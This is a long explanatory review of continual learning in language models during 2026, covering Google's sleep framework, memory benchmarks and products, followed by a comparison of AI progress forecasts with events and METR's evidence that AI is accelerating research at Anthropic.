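Self-distillation can go wrong in other ways too. Behrouz and colleagues' review of the new literature cites a 2026 study of mathematical reasoning by Kim and colleagues. A teacher that has seen the solution doesn't express doubt, so the student stops expressing it too. The student improved quickly on familiar problems, but its performance fell by up to 40% on unfamiliar ones. Other researchers found that training collapsed after many rounds, or that information leaked from the teacher to the student. For example, a student might learn to refer to a correction it has not seen. These failures matter more when an assistant updates every day than when a developer runs the method once and checks the result.

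### Google's sleep framework

Google's sleep framework combines several of these ideas. Google Research presented it publicly in *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026, though a first version of the paper had been online since September 2025. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 announced it in the headline of *告别知识截止日* (2026) as a farewell to the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no information about the world.

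The framework starts from a model like HOPE, with layers that change at different speeds. While it is awake, the model reads and its fast layers change. Sooner or later a fast layer's next update will overwrite something useful. The model then stops taking in text and sleeps, which begins with moving that knowledge to a slower layer:

1. The program calculates the fast layer's next update but does not apply it yet.
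2. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the updated fast layer, and a small new set of low-rank weights, called an expert, in the next slower layer.
3. It trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher. The practice text comes from the models themselves.
4. It applies the update for good, switches on the new expert, and clears the temporary experts that earlier sleeps had added to the fast layer.

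In the third step, the training maximises

(1 − a) · reward − a · divergence from the teacher

where a sets the balance between the two. The divergence is the one used in self-distillation. For the reward, the student sees the beginning of a text that the teacher wrote and has to continue it. It scores higher the closer it comes to the teacher's meaning and wording. Behrouz and colleagues added this part because a student could store the teacher's knowledge and still fail to use it.

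This step puts all the new knowledge into the new expert, so it doesn't overwrite the slow layer's older weights. Progressive Networks protected old tasks in much the same way, and they also grew with every task. The researchers suggest building spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed. This makes the method practical, but the spare weights eventually run out.

The second half of sleep, called dreaming, is an extended version of SEAL. The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, and the program keeps the most promising pieces along with a few random ones. It trains a copy of the model on each piece and rewards the model for those that improve the copy. While writing, the model also uses randomly chosen experts, which is meant to help it connect things it learned separately.

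The largest models in the experiments had 8 billion weights. On the Wikipedia questions, sleep scored 48.9% for single passages, 2.2 points more than SEAL, and 46.2% for 200 passages, 3.0 points more. Without dreaming, the single-passage score fell to 35.7%, not far above the untrained model's 31.9%, so most of the gain over the untrained model comes from dreaming, which SEAL had already introduced. On ARC puzzles, sleep scored 80% against SEAL's 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so the difference is 32 successes instead of 29.

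On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, sleep raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, while self-distillation alone reached 76.6%. The gap between the two methods is less than one problem, averaged over 16 attempts. A training step in sleep took about four times as long as one in supervised fine-tuning, but supervised fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as much total time to reach the same scores.

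The results on long texts are more striking. Sleep scored almost perfectly on questions about facts scattered through up to 10 million tokens, while Titans deteriorated sharply after about 1 million. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on this type of test, and it did much worse without that. Developers would rarely know in advance what kind of question an assistant at work would have to answer from its experience.

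The sleep framework plausibly explains how the steps could fit together, from reading a correction to storing it permanently, but in tests it performs only slightly better than its parts. It has not yet been tested on anything like six months of work, with many small updates of uneven quality.

The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it stores | When it updates | What protects old abilities | Largest model shown |
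|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Whatever helps with one puzzle or text | Before or during the answer | The changes are temporary | 8 billion weights |
| Titans | Associations from a long text, in a small memory | As the model reads | The main weights are frozen | 760 million |
| SEAL | Facts and their consequences | After reading a passage | Very little | 7 billion |
| Cartridges | One body of text, outside the model's weights | Offline, once per text | All the model's weights are frozen | 8 billion |
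| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Facts, in a few memory slots | After each batch of new facts | All other slots are frozen | 1.3 billion |
| HOPE | Recent and older patterns, in different layers | At the end of each chunk, at several speeds | The slow layers rarely change | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion converted |
| On-policy self-distillation | Corrections, examples and skills | After the model's own attempts | The model stays close to its earlier outputs | 14 billion |
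| Sleep framework | Recent experience, in new experts | Offline, at set intervals | New knowledge gets its own weights | 8 billion |

Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 70 times as many as the largest model in the table. Nobody has published a test of these methods at that size. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned that the company could build Titans into future Gemini models, according to *Are we in a continual learning overhang*.

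## 2026: what tests and products show about learning after release

Commercial models in 2026 carried experience forward mainly through context and notes, and researchers published at least ten tests of how well this works. An ordinary benchmark measures only a model's ability at one moment, by counting how many unrelated problems it solves, usually with a fresh start for each. Learning is the difference that earlier experience makes to later work, so to measure it researchers have to run the same system twice, once with that experience and once without.

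### Measuring the gain

Suppose the accountant tries two assistants on the same 20 summaries:

| Assistant | Right with a fresh start each time | Right when it keeps its experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| B | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |

A benchmark would rank A far above B, and A is still ahead when both keep their experience. But only B learned anything.

Rising scores don't reliably show learning either. If the last ten summaries happen to be easier, A might get six of the first ten right and all of the last ten without having learned anything. A copy of A with no memory would improve just as much, so testers can catch the mistake by comparing the two copies.

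The gain is the score with experience minus the score without it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide this by the room for improvement, so that they can average tasks with different scales:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

A's gain is zero. B's is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 50%. An assistant that went from 90% to 95% would also have a gain of 50%, although it got only one more summary right. The accountant therefore cannot choose an assistant from the gain alone. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa recommended weighing the score, the gain and the cost together.

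### A quarter of the possible improvement

Asawa's team published their benchmark in June 2026. It has six tasks, each a series of problems with a hidden structure that a model could not know from training. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where column names are cryptic and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The model can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks involve software, radio signals, epidemiology, sales forecasts and poker.

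All the models had frozen weights. The simplest system kept the whole history in the context window. Others kept a notepad, retrieved saved facts (Mem0) or maintained a playbook of lessons (ACE). Claude Code kept one long conversation and summarised it as it grew. These are some of the results, averaged over the six tasks:

| System | Model | Gain | Score relative to GPT-5.4 without memory | Cost per run |
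|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
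| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.2 |

The best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, measured against a perfect score rather than against what a person would learn. The small, cheap Gemini model gained much more than the large one, which shows that a model's ability and its learning are separate.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost the most and gained little. It is less clear for Mem0, which matched full context in both gain and price when the two used the same model.

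Performance also varied greatly by task. Claude Code achieved 65.1% of the possible gain on sales forecasts and 43.6% on the database, but no system learned the structure of the epidemiology task, apparently because of misleading correlations. A common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback. GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no gain on the first problem after conditions changed, so most of its learning came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. An assistant with this limitation would get better at one client's bookkeeping but start nearly from scratch with the next client.

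The series were short, with 90 problems at most, which favours keeping everything in context. Six months of work would be harder to fit. Two tests from the autumn, *AhaBench* (2026) and *Continual-ARC* (2026), are designed for longer periods. *SCLATE* (2026), from September, tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays. Every memory set-up did better than the same software without memory, whichever model it used. But when researchers added a separate memory system to software that already had one, the score fell in 11 of 50 comparisons. Together, SCLATE and the earlier study suggest that keeping notes works much better than having no memory, but not reliably better than keeping the full history in context when it fits.

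### A faster start, but the same finish

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) compared experienced and fresh agents on machine-learning research. Five models got 30 minutes for each problem, such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits noisy data. Each model ran as an experienced agent, which kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, and as a fresh agent, which started each problem without them. After a quarter of the time, the experienced agents led by an average of 24 points out of 100. At the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced agents were still ahead.

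The early lead seems to come largely from reaching a working solution sooner. Qin and colleagues averaged each agent's best score so far over the half-hour, counting it as zero until the agent had a working solution. Experience raised this average most for Kimi K3, by 21.3 points, and Kimi K3 also produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. If that solution scored 70, having it for an extra 9.2 minutes out of 30 would alone add about 21 points.

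This is useful, since an experienced employee also wastes less time at the start of a job. But the agents had not learned to do better work. Relevant written insights from earlier problems changed how they searched, but did not consistently improve their final results. Perhaps half an hour was long enough for a fresh agent to find most of what could be found.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 job roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The weights were frozen, but the agents could keep notes and skills. The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

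These numbers make the agents look less reliable on each level than they were. Because one failure forfeits all the later levels, an agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would clear only about 47% of all levels and finish 25% of the tasks. The headline score also isn't compared with a fresh copy's score, so it mixes learning with the ability the agent already had. It is good evidence that agents could not yet be trusted with a long series of assignments, but weaker evidence of why they failed.

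### When experience does harm

Training can overwrite an old skill, but even a model with frozen weights can perform worse if it retrieves a saved lesson that doesn't fit the task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolated this effect over 12 rounds of code repair by keeping the saved skills the same and changing only which tasks could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of bug improved or harmed overall performance. A note that one client's year starts in April could do similar harm if the software retrieved it for every client.

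Rewriting the notes is risky too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares memories that a model builds from all its experience at once with memories it updates in batches, and finds that repeated updates can introduce errors into useful memories.

Whether memory appears to help depends partly on how researchers arrange the tasks. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared ordinary series of coding, research and reasoning tasks with series designed so that part of an earlier solution would be useful later. The differences between better and worse memory designs were clear on the designed series but barely visible on the ordinary ones. On the ordinary series and on new tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse. Real jobs presumably fall between the two kinds of series, so a product's memory may help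 less in practice than it does on tests built around reuse.

Storing a fact is also only part of learning it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests systems on news, changes to software libraries, and users' personal histories. It covers six abilities:

- acquiring a fact
- replacing an outdated one
- working out an indirect reference
- combining new facts with old knowledge
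- noticing that a fact matters when nobody mentions it
- recognising what the system does not know

Systems that looked facts up and systems that trained on them both failed in systematic ways. The accountant needs the fifth ability when a request mentions only "Q1 revenue".

Models are also weak at turning experience into habit. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested 17 models on this in April, and none scored above 66%. The models scored 75.0% on learning to prefer something but only 17.6% on learning to hold back. Many corrections at work, including the one about January, require a model to hold back.

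### Where weight changes helped

Apart from ImprintBench, which included systems that trained on new information, these tests all used frozen weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, tried both approaches on the same 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-8B. The eight methods included two that rewrote instructions or a playbook, two kinds of supervised learning, two kinds of reinforcement learning, and two that compressed context. One of the supervised methods and one of the reinforcement methods used self-distillation to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. The researchers tested four kinds of change:

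| What changes | Task | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using software tools, then finance, then biology | Supervised self-distillation finished at or above its starting level in all three | Rewritten instructions lost their gains in finance during the biology stage |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | Ordinary reinforcement learning picked up some changes without steadily losing other facts | Rewritten instructions learned the most changes, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
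| Slow trends | Predicting from annual reports whether a share price will rise | Supervised self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, from about 50% | Rewritten instructions and ordinary reinforcement learning got worse on later years |
| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email program | Both a playbook and supervised training helped at every length | Success was still close to zero after ten steps |

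No method did best on every test. Supervised self-distillation was the best at accumulating skills, but it was poor at replacing facts, and its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. It keeps a model close to what it has already learned, which is less useful once some of that is false. The two compression methods mostly left the model unchanged, which limited both what it lost and what it learned, although Cartridges did fairly well on the annual reports.

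Some of these results are weaker than they look in the table. The 62% comes from the end of a series that stopped in 2020, when hardly any later years were left to test on. In the email task, a playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%, but that model trained on a stronger agent's successful runs rather than its own experience. None of the eight methods in the Wikipedia test looked up the current fact in a database, which is the obvious solution.

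Notes and context were enough when the lesson fitted into a few sentences and the model could tell when to use it, as with a procedure for sorting email. Weight changes did better when a pattern was spread thinly over many examples or the model had to hold several unrelated skills at once. They also did better in Fallah and colleagues' experiment with an adapting attacker, where self-distillation, which changes the weights, far outperformed examples in the context window.

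Comparing context with weight updates in a large model would settle the argument, but no study has done so yet. Asawa and colleagues tested large commercial models without updating their weights. The July study and Fallah and colleagues updated weights, but only in an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model would help both approaches, because it makes better use of notes in its context and is a better teacher for self-distillation, which updates the weights.

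### What customers could use

Memory had become routine in products by 2026. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have fixed procedures for memory and skills, and the agent can choose what to keep within them. Anthropic's Claude Tag works inside Slack, a workplace chat service, and remembers a team's preferences. A team can ask it to investigate outages but ignore warnings, and it then follows that instruction for everyone in the channel (AI Engineer, 2026). A note about the financial year could work the same way, so an assistant can now largely avoid Friday's repeated mistake, for a simple fact like this one, without any change to its weights.

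Anthropic's Wu reported that an internal version of Claude Tag was responsible for 65% of the code changes her product engineering team accepted. This shows that the tool is useful, but not how much memory contributes, because there is no figure for the same tool without memory.

Companies also replaced their models often. Claude Opus 5, which came out in the summer, had information up to May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Willison (2026) dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 to 11 November. Frequent releases help keep a model's general knowledge current, but the delay between the end of its data and its release limits how current it can be. If a company releases a model every three months, using data that end two months before the release, its latest model's knowledge is 3.5 months old on average. With weekly releases and the same delay, the average would still be just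 over two months, and reducing it further would require faster training and testing.

Updating an existing model is quicker than training a new one, but it can make the model forget facts it already knew. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained models on newer web text and counted the facts they gained and lost. Across different models, learning rates and adapter sizes, versions that learned more facts also forgot more, and the numbers gained and lost were often close.

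Cursor's coding model, Composer, goes furthest in learning from use. In September 2026 Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, described the test that ends each five-hour cycle, in a conversation titled *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Cursor releases the new version only if it does better on an internal benchmark, and otherwise discards it. This prevents obvious damage, but only to the abilities the benchmark covers. Because it is an ordinary benchmark, it shows whether the new version is better, but not whether the model has retained any user's correction.

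### Hundreds of small updates

O'Neill was less encouraging about updating a model for a single company. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese report on the conversation, both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation bring back catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates, and the model starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves more but adds little new knowledge.

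If O'Neill is right, this is a serious problem for self-distillation, the most promising method of the year. It did well over three stages in the July study and over five groups of scenarios in Fallah and colleagues' experiment, but a product would need to handle far more updates. A company that updated its model every five hours would reach 200 updates in six weeks. Composer may last longer than that because it uses reinforcement learning and pools feedback from a great many users, but one accounting firm could not pool feedback from that many people.

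O'Neill gave no measurements, and Baseten sells model training, so the remark is weaker evidence than a published experiment. But it fits the reports of self-distillation collapsing after many rounds, and O'Neill sees many customers' attempts. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether a method that works after five updates still works after 500.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that a base model saturates if a developer keeps training it indefinitely, which is why companies eventually train a new one. He and the other speakers expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. Continual learning would then arrive gradually, with no obvious date. Faster releases would also do little to help models learn what only one firm knows,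 unless the hourly model could keep that firm's lessons separate.

The leading laboratories still treated the problem as open in the autumn. In October, Google Research presented its sleep framework as a research method, not as a feature of Gemini. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports on a transcript of a May investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently described continual learning as central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

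### The claims that were due

The first forecast to reach its deadline came from Testingthewaters, a user of the online forum LessWrong. In 2025 this user predicted that, within six months, researchers would have a small model about as good as GPT-4 that constantly updated its weights and so had effectively no context limit. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, marked this as false. Testingthewaters replied that the forecast still had until 1 February 2026 and put its probability at about 75%. The reviewer accepted the correction.

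No such model had appeared by the end of February. The closest work Testingthewaters could name was the end-to-end test-time training described earlier, and even its supporter was unsure whether it would scale to GPT-4's level. Matching GPT-4 was probably the easier half of the forecast. Qwen3-8B, a small model, is already far better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics. In June, Fallah and colleagues made it learn during use, but they showed this on only one kind of task. Well-judged forecasts made at 75% are still wrong a quarter of the time, so one miss is only weak evidence against the forecaster.

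Patel's forecast that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026 came true in substance, though arguably not in wording. Cursor's Composer learns from use and Anthropic's Claude Tag keeps what a team tells it, but Cursor calls its method real-time RL and Anthropic's speaker described team memory. Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that skill files and context would solve the problem well enough within the year is plausible for programming and simple preferences, but it looks too optimistic for a long series of office assignments, where the best set-up with notes and skills finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

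Sholto Douglas made the boldest prediction, that continual learning would probably be solved in a satisfying way by the end of 2026. On the narrow definition, which requires the weights to change during deployment, this prediction will fail unless something unexpected happens in the last weeks of December. Models were still normally deployed with frozen weights at the end of November. Composer is the best counterexample, but each version stays fixed while people use it, and it learns what helps users on average.

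Douglas's claim has most likely failed under the broad definition too, though by a smaller margin, because customers can now tell an assistant something once and have it remember. "Solved" should mean more than that. The best gain on Asawa and colleagues' benchmark was about 25%, experienced research agents finished no better than fresh ones, and saved lessons sometimes made performance worse. The newest models in these tests include Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Fable 5.2 was not tested and may well use its notes better, but it would have to use them much better to change this conclusion.

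## 2025 to December 2026: forecasts of AI progress compared with events

Sholto Douglas's forecast for continual learning looks too early, but many other forecasts from the same two years turned out to be too late. The period began with a disappointing release, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had given people reason to expect a great deal of it. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford recalls that GPT-3 was useful in ways GPT-2 had not been, that GPT-4 did very well on a bar exam, and that o3's results in December 2024 went well beyond expectations. Wildeford considered GPT-5 only a small step in intelligence.

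Ryan Greenblatt had also seen good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training larger models. A model that could complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August would have been one sign of such progress. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of about three hours, according to Understanding AI (2026). In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. Progress was about 50% faster than usual, but the extra training had not produced a very large jump.

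He therefore cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. A reader suggested that he was inferring too much from one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap. He replied at Redwood Research that most of the change was based on 2025 as a whole.

At one doubling every 135 days, going from three-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes a little over six months. In February 2026, six months after GPT-5, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. People who had hoped for eight-hour tasks by August 2025 were about half a year too early.

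### Predictions that came due in 2025

Bolder predictions missed by wider margins. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* covers eight claims that AI would reach a dramatic level of ability or impact in 2025 or very soon after, and counts none as true. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. One user expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best model reached 37.2%. Another expected an agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

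Some claims were hard to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The reviewer marked this false "in the relevant sense", because line counts are a poor measure of who does the work. A reviewer who counted lines might have judged it differently.

The reviewer also warns that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect the most progress, so a collection of such predictions will look too optimistic even if the average researcher is too cautious. Requiring every forecaster to answer the same questions avoids much of this problem.

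In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast AI progress in 2025 by answering a set of fixed questions. She later reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had slightly overestimated scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. She had underestimated the annual revenue of leading AI companies, forecasting about $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion.

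### Forecasts that were too slow

By late 2026 the errors mostly ran the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Some came from a forecasting panel that he had joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
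| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

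Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%. If progress multiplies the score, the natural next step is a rise from 10% to 20%.

The list is short, and Todd chose it himself. The questions are also closely related, since the same improved models raised scores in mathematics and programming and brought in more revenue. Several wrong forecasts may therefore reflect one mistake about the general trend. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

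Cotra revised her 2026 forecasts within weeks. On 14 January she predicted that by December the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The best result then was about five hours, and extrapolating the older trend gave a little under 20 by December. In February, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she now expected more than 100 hours, if that could be measured.

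METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least sometimes. Greenblatt's August forecast of a doubling every 170 days implied about six hours by February, which is within the confidence interval. Cotra also doubted that very long tasks would remain a useful measure, since people can divide most year-long projects into shorter pieces. It may never be possible to score her new forecast, though it may well have been better than her old one.

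### One wrong number in the biological anchors model

Cotra's best-known forecast, from 2020, came from her biological anchors model. The model used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. It then estimated when somebody could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. The median date was around 2050.

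Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in 2026. In a reply to readers on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he argued that nearly everything in it had held up except its estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra had based that estimate on the only study available at the time and had rounded the result down. Alexander thought that rounding up would still have produced a forecast date much too late.

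A mistake in one input can nearly double the wait that a forecast predicts, even if all the other inputs are right. Suppose the required training run takes a million times more computation than anyone can afford, and cheaper chips and higher spending double the affordable amount every year. If better algorithms also make each unit of computation 30% more effective each year, the effective total grows 2.6-fold a year and the wait is about 14 years. If they make each unit three times as effective each year, the total grows sixfold a year and the wait is less than eight years.

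One reader suspected that social pressure had led Cotra to choose a respectable-sounding date. The reader argued that if her figure for algorithmic progress had been higher, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. As evidence, the reader noted that when Cotra later moved her date to an earlier year, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that a closer look had made him less inclined to believe this. The suspicion is hard to test, but the five changes show that the model could produce earlier dates.

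One of the model's inputs has proved wrong, and forecasters who use better data now get much earlier dates. The model's own date could still be right, because the kind of AI it describes has not arrived.

### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* made dozens of dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd later cited a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, the 15 months from April 2025 to July 2026 covered about 11 months of the scenario, so progress was roughly four months behind.

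The measures behind this average differed widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the predicted speed on one version of the forecast and 0.66 times on another. There are two versions because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

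The result also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the median of all individual predictions was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they preferred the less favorable method and published every result in a spreadsheet.

In February 2026 they also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered this speedup several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, daily updates to a model's weights do not begin until early 2027.

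### What forecasters expected in mathematics

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Early in 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which perhaps nobody had seriously attempted. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of open problems more important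 than the Erdős problems it solved early in the year.

The survey's median was therefore about 28 years too late. McLau, who had given 60% for 2025, was about nine months too early. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had expected AI mathematicians of this quality so soon. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Whether extrapolating from earlier scores would have predicted such a jump depends on the starting date. On FrontierMath, the best score was about 2% in November 2024, about 24% after OpenAI announced o3 in December, 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100, so it helps to convert them into odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. A score of 40% gives odds of 0.67, and 94% gives odds of about 16.

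Whether the gain in the first nine months of 2026 counts as a capability jump depends on where the earlier trend starts. If it starts at o3's announcement, the gain was clearly a jump. The odds roughly doubled between then and the end of 2025, then rose more than twentyfold in the next nine months, which would have taken over four years at the previous rate. If the trend starts in November 2024, when the score was 2%, the odds rose about 33-fold in 13 months. Continuing that rate for nine more months gives a score of about 88%, close to what happened.

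A forecaster who believed the faster trend could have got this benchmark roughly right, as Cotra did. In January she expected a score of around 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. But she also thought AI probably would not be able to write a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal by then. Forecasters could extrapolate from earlier FrontierMath scores but had almost no data on publishable discoveries by AI.

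Todd had also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and real discoveries. Armstrong and Sotala's example of progress that needs insight was another Millennium Prize problem, but improving existing kinds of model was enough to solve a problem of that class. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. His objection limits what the results show about mathematicians' work as a whole, but it does not make the survey's forecast date more accurate.

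### METR's evidence of faster research

In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

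The main public measure combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4.

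METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

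In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. These public data could mean that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, rather than a speedup from AI assistance. The industry isn't moving at four times its old speed, as it should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first.

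This objection to the graph is good and partly compatible with METR's account of late 2025. It cannot settle why Anthropic is still moving fast, because METR's evidence on this is secret. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the graph also fits well with a single jump at the first Claude Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased ones show continued acceleration.

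If METR is right, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose one third of normal progress comes from more computation for training and two thirds from better algorithms. To double the total without extra computation, algorithms must supply five thirds instead of two thirds, so they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

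speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computation for experiments)

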